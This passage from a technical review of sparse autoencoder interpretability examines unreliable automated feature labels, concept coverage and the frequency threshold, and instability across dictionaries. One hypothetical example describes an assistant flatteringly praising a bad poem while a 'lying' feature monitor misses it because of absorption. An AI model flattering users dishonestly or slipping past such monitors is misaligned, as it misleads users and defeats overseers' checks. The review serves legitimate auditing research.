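According to this table, the features cause most of the trouble, not the labelling model, since no label could fit a feature that fires on unrelated texts. The percentages are rough, however. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful sorting of 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29, while the researchers' own scored 0.60 to 0.65.

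The same comparison shows that automated scores can mislead. A rule that sorted features using only these scores classified 58% of the features with no common pattern as well explained.

### Too broad, too narrow, or true only of the strongest examples

A label's breadth depends partly on which snippets the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were specific but often failed to describe its weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of them but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

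*SAEExplainer* gives an example of a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature as being about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart.

A broad label can also be true of many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. Of these, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". The experts' notes show that some of these 101 differed, with one firing in algebra and another in several languages. The rate of shared labels may be lower in a whole dictionary, because this collection concentrates on grammar and covers many layers. Still, an auditor who finds ten features labelled "sadness" can't tell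 from the labels whether the features represent different kinds of sadness or the same kind.

A label can also describe every text on which a feature fires and still mislead, because the feature does not fire on other texts that fit the label equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, without showing it the label. They studied a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

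Bad imitations don't explain this. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The share of unreliable features may well be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four fifths of the features they sampled, which either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text around them was cut short.

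### When the output matters more than the input

The standard pipeline describes the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads Gemma 2 9B to produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no obvious common theme, and its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

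Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a model's weights, without any text, to calculate which output tokens a feature's direction makes more likely. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". To check the calculation, they removed some of these features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models ran. Removing a feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched feature did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer.

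Even when a label correctly describes the inputs that activate a feature, an auditor may not learn much from it about how the feature affects the model's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that the effects on the model's predictions were rarely consistent across them. A feature labelled "guilt" might therefore detect guilt reliably and still affect the model's answers differently in different conversations.

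### Reading a social meaning into a word

In a search for social concepts, the most worrying error is mistaking a pattern in the wording for a state of mind. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M on words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". Depending on the layer and dictionary, 18% to 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. One GPT-2 feature did so for 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "win", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Its label on Neuronpedia was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

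This could happen with social concepts. A feature for the word "mean" could get the label "unkindness" if its strongest examples happened to be about unkind people, even if it also fired when "mean" meant "average". Another feature in *SAEExplainer* fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia labelled it "third-person singular verbs", but a different labelling model might as easily have written "hostility". None of these studies measures how often labelling models make this mistake. The two models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested with dictionaries are also small and old.

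### A feature labelled "theory of mind"

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Neuronpedia lists a feature labeled "theory of mind" in a 131,072-feature dictionary for layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label from the feature's strongest activations. Anyone searching the dictionary for mental-state concepts would want to look at this feature.

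However, a 2026 copy of the page gives almost no evidence for checking the label. It shows the notice "No Known Activations" in place of the activating texts, although it also reports that the feature fires on 0.162% of tokens. That is about one token in 600, far more often than general text is likely to discuss theory of mind as a research subject. If the label is roughly right, the feature probably responds to something more common, such as "she thought" or "he didn't know".

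The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most, including "Wishlist" and ".notification". These tokens have nothing to do with minds, but that is only weak evidence against the label, because Liu and Deng found that hardly any features in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B promote a coherent group of tokens. The early layer is also a reason for caution about the label, because Ait Hou and Hwa found that word form influenced GPT-2's neurons most in early layers and less with depth.

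An auditor with access to the model could test the feature on three short texts:

- A textbook passage about theory of mind.
- A story in which someone moves a child's toy while the child is away, and the child then looks for it in the old place. The story shouldn't use words such as "thinks" or "believes".
- The same story, except that the child watches the toy being moved and looks in the new place.

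If the feature fired only on the textbook passage, it would represent an academic subject, like the Claude 3 Sonnet feature for neuroscience books. If it fired on the first story but not the second, across many such pairs, that would be good evidence that it tracks mistaken beliefs.

Layer 15 of the same model has a feature labelled just "mind". One of the tokens it promotes is the Chinese character for "heart" or "mind", so it may represent the word more than the activity of thinking about minds. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled a feature in layer 11 "Introduction to a topic", while o4-mini described the same feature as philosophical or existential discussion, especially about the meaning of life. A keyword search for "existential" would find this feature only under o4-mini's label. Labelling models can also agree on the topic but not on how broad it is. For a feature in a Llama Scope dictionary,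 Claude Sonnet 4.5 described references to family members and their care, while GPT-5 described references to individual people, especially in family roles.

### Dictionaries with random parts

High interpretability scores may not show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts, though people often read them that way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay random. These SAEs should have scored much lower if high scores depended on finding the model's concepts, but they did not.

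In the most successful partly random dictionary, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The researchers sampled 200 live features from this dictionary and 200 from an ordinary one, both for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature and then used it to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. Its average accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random dictionary (0.88 in the paper's main text, as opposed to its abstract) and 0.90 for the ordinary one. The gap was somewhat larger for detecting known concepts, at 0.66 against 0.72, and the two dictionaries were about equal on editing facts, at 0.73 against 0.72.

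There is strong evidence that a good score for an automated label doesn't show that the feature's direction is one the model uses. McCann cites a result by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights got scores similar to those from trained models. A score measures whether a short description predicts when the feature fires, and many patterns in text are easy to describe whether or not the model uses them as concepts.

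The partly random SAE could still learn a great deal, so this comparison does not show that ordinary SAE features are no better than random ones. Its encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was trained without restriction, and the labels describe only when features fire. The limit on the directions also allows considerable change. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with another at right angles to that starting direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

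When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's patterns at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The automated score therefore depends on whether a dictionary has learned when its features should fire, but it is a poor test of their directions. The interpretability results come from a single training run of each kind. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

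### Why most flagged features can be false

Even a good labelling model can produce a mostly wrong shortlist when the features an auditor wants are rare. Take a dictionary of 131,072 features, and suppose that 300 of them are social. A labelling model gives a social label to 80% of the social features and, by mistake, to 1% of the rest:

| | Social label | No social label |
|---|---|---|
| 300 social features | 240 | 60 |
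| 130,772 other features | about 1,308 | about 129,464 |

The auditor gets a list of about 1,548 features labeled social, of which only 240, or 16%, are social. The rest are errors, and there are so many because the dictionary has more than 400 other features for every social one, so even a 1% error rate produces a large number of false labels. If the dictionary had no social features, the list would still contain about 1,311 entries, so a long list of social labels is not in itself evidence that the model represents social concepts.

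These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common social features are. With 3,000 social features instead of 300, about 65% of the list would be correct.

A second test can remove wrongly flagged features from the list. Suppose the auditor tests each flagged feature on new texts, and 90% of the social features pass but only 5% of the others do. That leaves 216 social features and about 65 others, so 77% of the shorter list is correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Asking another language model to read the same strongest examples wouldn't help much, because both models could label a feature for "Hates" in film titles as hostility.

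The same problem arises when an auditor selects features by how well they predict some behaviour instead of by their labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that anyone who examines thousands of features will find many that match the behaviour by chance, and proposes a statistical method for limiting the share of such false discoveries.

Further tests of the flagged features can't recover the 60 social features that never got a social label. In this example, the second test wrongly rejects another 24, so the auditor misses 84 of the 300. Finding the first 60 would require a method that doesn't rely on labels, such as attribution.

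## Missing concepts and the size of the dictionary

Even perfect labels can't help an auditor find a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Coverage is the share of a model's concepts that have their own feature. Nobody knows how many concepts a large language model represents, so researchers can only measure coverage against a list they wrote themselves. Any such list leaves out the concepts an auditor most hopes to discover. Coverage of the listed concepts therefore indicates coverage of the unlisted ones only if the same factors determine whether each kind gets a feature.

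### Coverage against a list

In board games it is easy to write a long list of concepts that a model ought to represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and as many on Othello-GPT. Their main chess list had 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each entry $g$ in the list $G$, they found the single feature that detected it best, and then averaged the scores:

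$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i, g)$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires). A dictionary with a perfect detector for every concept would score 1. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. The probe results show that the models represent the pieces, so the low coverage comes from the dictionaries. Doubling their size from 4,096 to 8,192 features improved coverage, although the usual measures of reconstruction hardly changed.

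The score also depends on how the researchers word the list. The interpretable features mostly distinguished "mine" from "yours", as in the earlier work on Othello-GPT, so a list written in terms of black and white would have made the dictionaries look worse than they were. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only activations from just before White's moves, where the two descriptions coincide. They acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. Bookkeeping also affects the score. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) used the same test suite for Othello, and its coverage could not exceed 0.667 because the suite divided by 192 properties when only 128 were in use.

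### Boroughs, elements and foods

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with lists of familiar things. For each concept, they followed the same procedure:

1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five strongest features and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each.
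3. A person judged whether any label singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the feature responded to.

A label such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count. With "especially" instead of "such as", it would just pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

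The procedure can make mistakes in both directions. It misses a feature that ranks sixth on the prompt or has a bad label, and it counts a feature for only part of a concept as coverage. Still, the boroughs are a clear case of information in a model that a search of its largest dictionary can miss. For two in five boroughs, searching by name would mostly fail.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get a feature in four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each, all with unambiguous one-word names, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones did not. The frequency a concept needed to get a feature was similar in all four categories, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

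### One over the number of live features

In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The change is gradual, so a concept at this threshold has about an even chance. The next table applies the rule to dictionaries of different sizes. It also converts tokens into 100,000-word novels, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The first two rows assume that the rule holds for other models and that every feature is live.

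| Live features | A concept has an even chance if it occurs | In novels |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (a small open dictionary) | once in 16,000 tokens | 8 times per novel |
| 131,072 (a larger open dictionary) | once in 131,000 tokens | once per novel |
| 1.0 million (smallest for Claude 3 Sonnet) | once in 1.0 million tokens | once in 8 novels |
| 2.7 million (middle) | once in 2.7 million tokens | once in 20 novels |
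| 12 million (largest) | once in 12 million tokens | once in 90 novels |
| 1 billion (hypothetical) | once in a billion tokens | once in 7,500 novels |

Suppose that embarrassment at being thanked for someone else's favour comes up once in a billion tokens. That is about 83 times too rare for the largest dictionary. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it would need about 2.9 billion in total. It would also need far more training text, since each feature presumably takes some minimum number of examples to learn. Yet the model might represent this kind of embarrassment well. If it had trained on ten trillion tokens, its training data would have included about 10,000 examples.

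Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expect that finding them all in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

There is a simple reason for the importance of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to spend a limited number of features. If concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ features, the expected loss is

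$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and all have the same strength when present. Each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no feature and only $\lambda$ if it has one, so giving concept $i$ a feature lowers the average loss by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the concept's frequency. The best use of $N$ features is therefore to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts.

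How strongly the model represents a concept should also affect whether the dictionary includes it. Reconstruction error is a squared length, so leaving out a concept that adds half as much to the activation causes a quarter of the error. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the weaker concept would have to occur four times as often to be equally worth including. A model may well represent a minor character's mood more weakly than the name of a city. If so, the rule overestimates the chance that the dictionary includes moods.

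The rule could also fail if a few common concepts use many features. A dictionary can keep adding features to cover a curved representation, such as a circle, with each feature covering a small stretch. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with one such concept, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. They couldn't determine whether this happens in real models, and some of the curved shapes they tested used few features. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are mildly reassuring. When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped, whereas severe waste of this kind should have put the largest dictionary's curve behind the other two.

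Rarity seems to matter for images too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a search of a dictionary for bird photographs found no feature for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show them.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a dictionary against a complete list of true features if they generate the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues, who also built the partly random dictionaries, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. The most common features could appear in as many as one activation in 16, and the rarest in as few as one in 316,000. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so it had exactly the capacity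 it needed.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one) recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The frequencies help explain how a dictionary can reconstruct so much while missing so many features. With this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the rarest half for less than 1%. A dictionary could miss the rarest half with almost no effect on its explained variance.

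But frequency isn't the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. The last three still explained about 67% of the variance.

These results are much worse than the Claude 3 Sonnet rule would predict. With 3,200 features, the threshold should be about one activation in 3,200, and about 54% of the true features were more common than that. TopK came fairly close to this prediction. If the other designs learned features strictly in order of frequency, they stopped at those appearing in about one activation in 30 to 40.

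Part of the gap may arise because the two studies defined success differently. Korznikov and colleagues required a learned direction to match the true one, while Templeton and colleagues required only a feature whose label named the concept. A feature can fire on the right text even if its direction is wrong. An auditor who searches labels only needs features that meet the looser standard, so the 7–9% figure may exaggerate how much such a search would miss.

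Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, because the features in their test occurred independently. But their test was unusually hard in one respect, because features interfere with one another far more in its 100 dimensions than in Gemma 2 2B. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in their test, compared with 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B.

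Other synthetic tests show how much such choices matter. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. With 3,072 equally common true features, TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288, it was 0.18. Recovery also generally fell as the features' frequencies became more uneven. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which setting is most like a real model.

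They also proposed replacing the encoder with a method that calculates the best feature strengths separately for each activation. It recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 settings. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and the ordinary SAEs failed because of how they learn. But in two small language models, the new method's features were no better than those of ordinary SAEs at detecting known concepts, so success on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that a search of a real model will find more.

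*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark with 16,384 true features. Some tend to occur together, and others occur only when a broader feature is present, as "dog" does with "animal". The dictionaries have only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries are presumably also too small. The features of the best design detected their closest true features with an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the 4,096 most common true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a best case for SAEs because every concept in the benchmark is built as a straight direction.

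That is a good reason to distrust a design that fails the benchmark, but it doesn't give a coverage figure for any real model, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a model has and how those features are related. The ranking of designs is also unstable. Matryoshka did best in their tests but worst of four designs when Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own training settings.

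The synthetic tests are therefore strong evidence that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still lack most of the rare concepts, but they don't reliably show what share of those concepts is missing from any given dictionary of a real model.

### Information without a feature of its own

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the dictionary's reconstruction, because several broad features can together specify a narrow concept. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The missing London boroughs may likewise be present as combinations of features for London, local government and a part of the city.

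Several narrow features can together identify a broader concept. Suppose three chess features each fire on a different third of the positions with a knight on F3, and nowhere else. Each has an F1 score of only 0.5, so coverage for this entry is 0.5, but an auditor who knew all three could tell exactly when the knight was there. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by finding features that were right about a piece on a square at least 95% of the time in one set of games, then predicting that piece in other games whenever any of those features fired. The best scores rose from 0.48 to 0.85 for chess and from 0.52 to 0.95 for Othello. Dictionaries trained on a chess model with random weights scored only 0.01, so the method doesn't succeed just by having many features to choose from. Probes still did better, which suggests that the dictionaries had lost some of the information or held it in a form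 that this simple rule didn't recover.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the information also remains when a specialised feature fires in place of a general one.

A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. This helps an auditor reading the features active on a particular text, but is little help to one searching the labels. For example, a model might represent relief at a death after a long illness only through its features for grief and relief. On a text about such a death, the first auditor could see both features fire and draw the right conclusion. The second would find "grief" and "relief" in the list of labels, expect both, and have no reason to connect them. Even on the right text, the pair is ambiguous, because the same person might feel both emotions, or one relative might be grieving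 while another is relieved.

### Which social concepts are common enough

A dictionary with a million or more live features should include ordinary moods and social acts. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary already has features for sadness, wanting to be alone and inner conflict. Apologies, flattery, jealousy and lies come up far more often than once in eight novels. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, some of these concepts would be closer to the threshold for getting a feature.

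Combinations of concepts can be much rarer than the concepts themselves. If grief were present on one token in 20,000, and one in 1,000 of those instances were mixed with relief, the mixture would occur once in 20 million tokens. That is too rare to have an even chance of getting its own feature in the largest dictionary, although grief and relief are both common. Nested states of mind, such as pretending not to notice that a friend is lying, are similarly rare, as are customs known mainly to small communities or described mostly in languages that are scarce in the training text.

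These are estimates, because Templeton and colleagues tested the rule only on things with one-word names. Counting a word is a poor way to measure how often a social concept occurs, since people describe grief without naming it. An auditor could instead have a language model mark every instance in a sample of text. If the model was reliable and found none in 36 million randomly chosen tokens, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the concept occurs less than once in 12 million tokens. Social concepts also tend to extend over whole sentences, and it is unclear whether a mood that lasts for 30 tokens should count as one occurrence or 30.

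The rule is least informative about concepts that arise mainly in conversations with an assistant, such as a user confiding in the model because they are ashamed to tell a friend. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were not trained on such conversations, although the model was trained on many. In the tests on elements, cities, animals and foods, the dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's text or in the model's. If it matters in the dictionary's text, a concept could be common in the model's daily use and still have almost no chance of getting a feature.

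## Whether different dictionaries agree

An auditor can get different lists of features from two dictionaries trained on the same activations. If the lists differ a lot, each dictionary is one of many possible descriptions of the model's activity, not an inventory of its concepts, and search results depend partly on which dictionary the auditor used.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) says that a canonical inventory must be unique, with no other list that does equally well. It must also be complete, and its entries must be atomic, so that none of them breaks down into smaller ones.

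### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when the San Francisco feature became two features and then eleven. Splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to find and together cover the original. *A is for Absorption* describes a dictionary with one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", and an auditor can use both. Splitting is worse when the general concept no longer has its own feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a dictionary that has features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

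In absorption, the general feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire in certain cases where a more specific feature fires instead, much as happened with the grief feature on the sentence about the bereaved mother. In Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but didn't fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it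 in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features.

Absorption also affects features for people. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own feature.

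This could mislead an auditor. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for lying, which activates on false alibis and fraud, and a narrower one for white lies told to spare someone's feelings. The narrower feature's direction includes the direction for lying, so the lying feature doesn't activate on white lies. An auditor monitoring an assistant with the lying feature sees nothing when the assistant tells a user that a terrible poem is wonderful, and wrongly concludes that the model doesn't represent this praise as false. The model's activations do contain the direction for lying, but as part of the narrower feature, which might be labeled "compliments". A probe for lying could still detect it.

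Hedging has a different cause. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, use the term for what happens when a dictionary is too small to give each of two correlated concepts its own feature. The one feature it does learn then mixes in part of the other concept. Say that grief and survivor's guilt have perpendicular directions of length 1. Grief occurs alone in 20% of activations and together with survivor's guilt in 5%, and survivor's guilt never occurs without grief. If the dictionary has only one feature, at an angle $\theta$ from grief towards guilt, and it both reads and writes along that direction, the average squared error is

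$$0.30 - \left[\,0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\right]$$

With pure grief ($\theta = 0$), the error is 0.050. The error is lowest, about 0.038, at 13 degrees, where the feature contains nearly a quarter as much guilt as grief. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with the same frequencies and also got a ratio of about a quarter. When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature instead contains a negative amount of the second.

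One test for hedging in real models adds 64 features to a finished dictionary, continues training, and measures how far the old features' directions move along the new ones. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but make absorption worse, so changing the size can't fix both problems.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

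Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known attempt to keep general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$ and require the first $m_1$ features to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. The full loss also has a term for reviving dead features. The smallest reconstruction uses only the first $m_1$ features, so a general feature among them still has to activate on "Lily" even if a later feature is specific to that name. In Gemma 2 2B, this design considerably reduced absorption and made features better at detecting known concepts, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

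However, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects the innermost dictionaries more because they are small. Adjusting how much each size counts in the loss balanced the two problems better but didn't remove either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

### What a larger dictionary adds

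Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from one into another, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

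In one dictionary for GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in a dictionary half the size, and such features tended to lower the error. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart at all. The other features mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary had, in narrower or combined form.

The researchers then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to test whether they break down further. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". This is good evidence that the feature isn't atomic, but weaker evidence that the model itself builds its concept of Einstein from these parts. On average, the second SAE used four components per feature and explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The study covered two language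 models and no very large dictionaries, so it doesn't rule out that the lists of features stop changing at sizes like those used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The same data and a different random start

Besides size, the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting values can by itself change which features the dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave each run the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder pattern and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

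Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions of its activity from its label scored 0.865. The closest feature in another dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, so an auditor with only that dictionary might never have learned that the country-name feature could exist.

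The 30% figure probably understates how many concepts two dictionaries share. If one dictionary splits a concept that the other keeps whole, at most one of the parts can count as shared. Two directions 50 degrees apart also don't count as a match, even if they fire on similar text.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a looser test and far more runs. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and checked, for each feature, how many of the other 95 contained any direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. The next table shows the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable) and in at most 5% (unstable), for several designs:

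| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Of the designs compared, the older L1 penalty produces the most stable dictionaries, though they also reconstruct activations worst. More training made TopK dictionaries more stable up to a point, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

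Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. These results are mildly reassuring for an auditor interested in people and minds, but some unstable features may represent rare concepts, which an auditor is least likely to have thought of.

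Taken together, the unstable features of one dictionary covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, so instability doesn't mean that the information is missing. Similarly, two people can each describe every position on a map, one using steps north and east and the other using steps north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries found the plane but divided it up differently each time. Whether this explains every unstable feature in a real model is an open question.

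Checking whether features reappear in other runs can also reveal a failure that label scores miss. Dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights contained few stable features, yet the feature labels could still score well.

### More data and better reconstruction

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a dictionary trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to that of the large run at the smaller sizes. Using the strict test of Paulo and Belrose, these are the shares of features that matched the large run for Gemma 2 2B:

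| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data helps, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will converge on the same features if further conditions hold, including that only one set of features gives the lowest loss and that training finds it. Neither condition is certain to hold for a real model. The overlap might also be lower if the runs used different seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random values.

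### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that an inventory may exist after all. (All three also worked on the position paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.) They assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, and they call the concept directions atoms. They also assume that at most $K$ atoms are present at once and that the directions are distinct enough to work out each atom's strength from the activation. If the model's inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms would need at least $2K$ features on some inputs.

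Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom and are only approximate. For these, the theory offers what the paper calls the recovery principle, which says that as dictionaries grow, they recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Number the atoms from most to least frequent, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is present. A dictionary with $m$ features then recovers atom $i$ if

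$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. In words, an atom has to be common compared with all the atoms beyond the $m$-th put together. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The dictionary allows the right number of active features, $K$.
- No atom is present every time some other atom is. A separate theorem covers simple hierarchies, such as "dog" and "pet".
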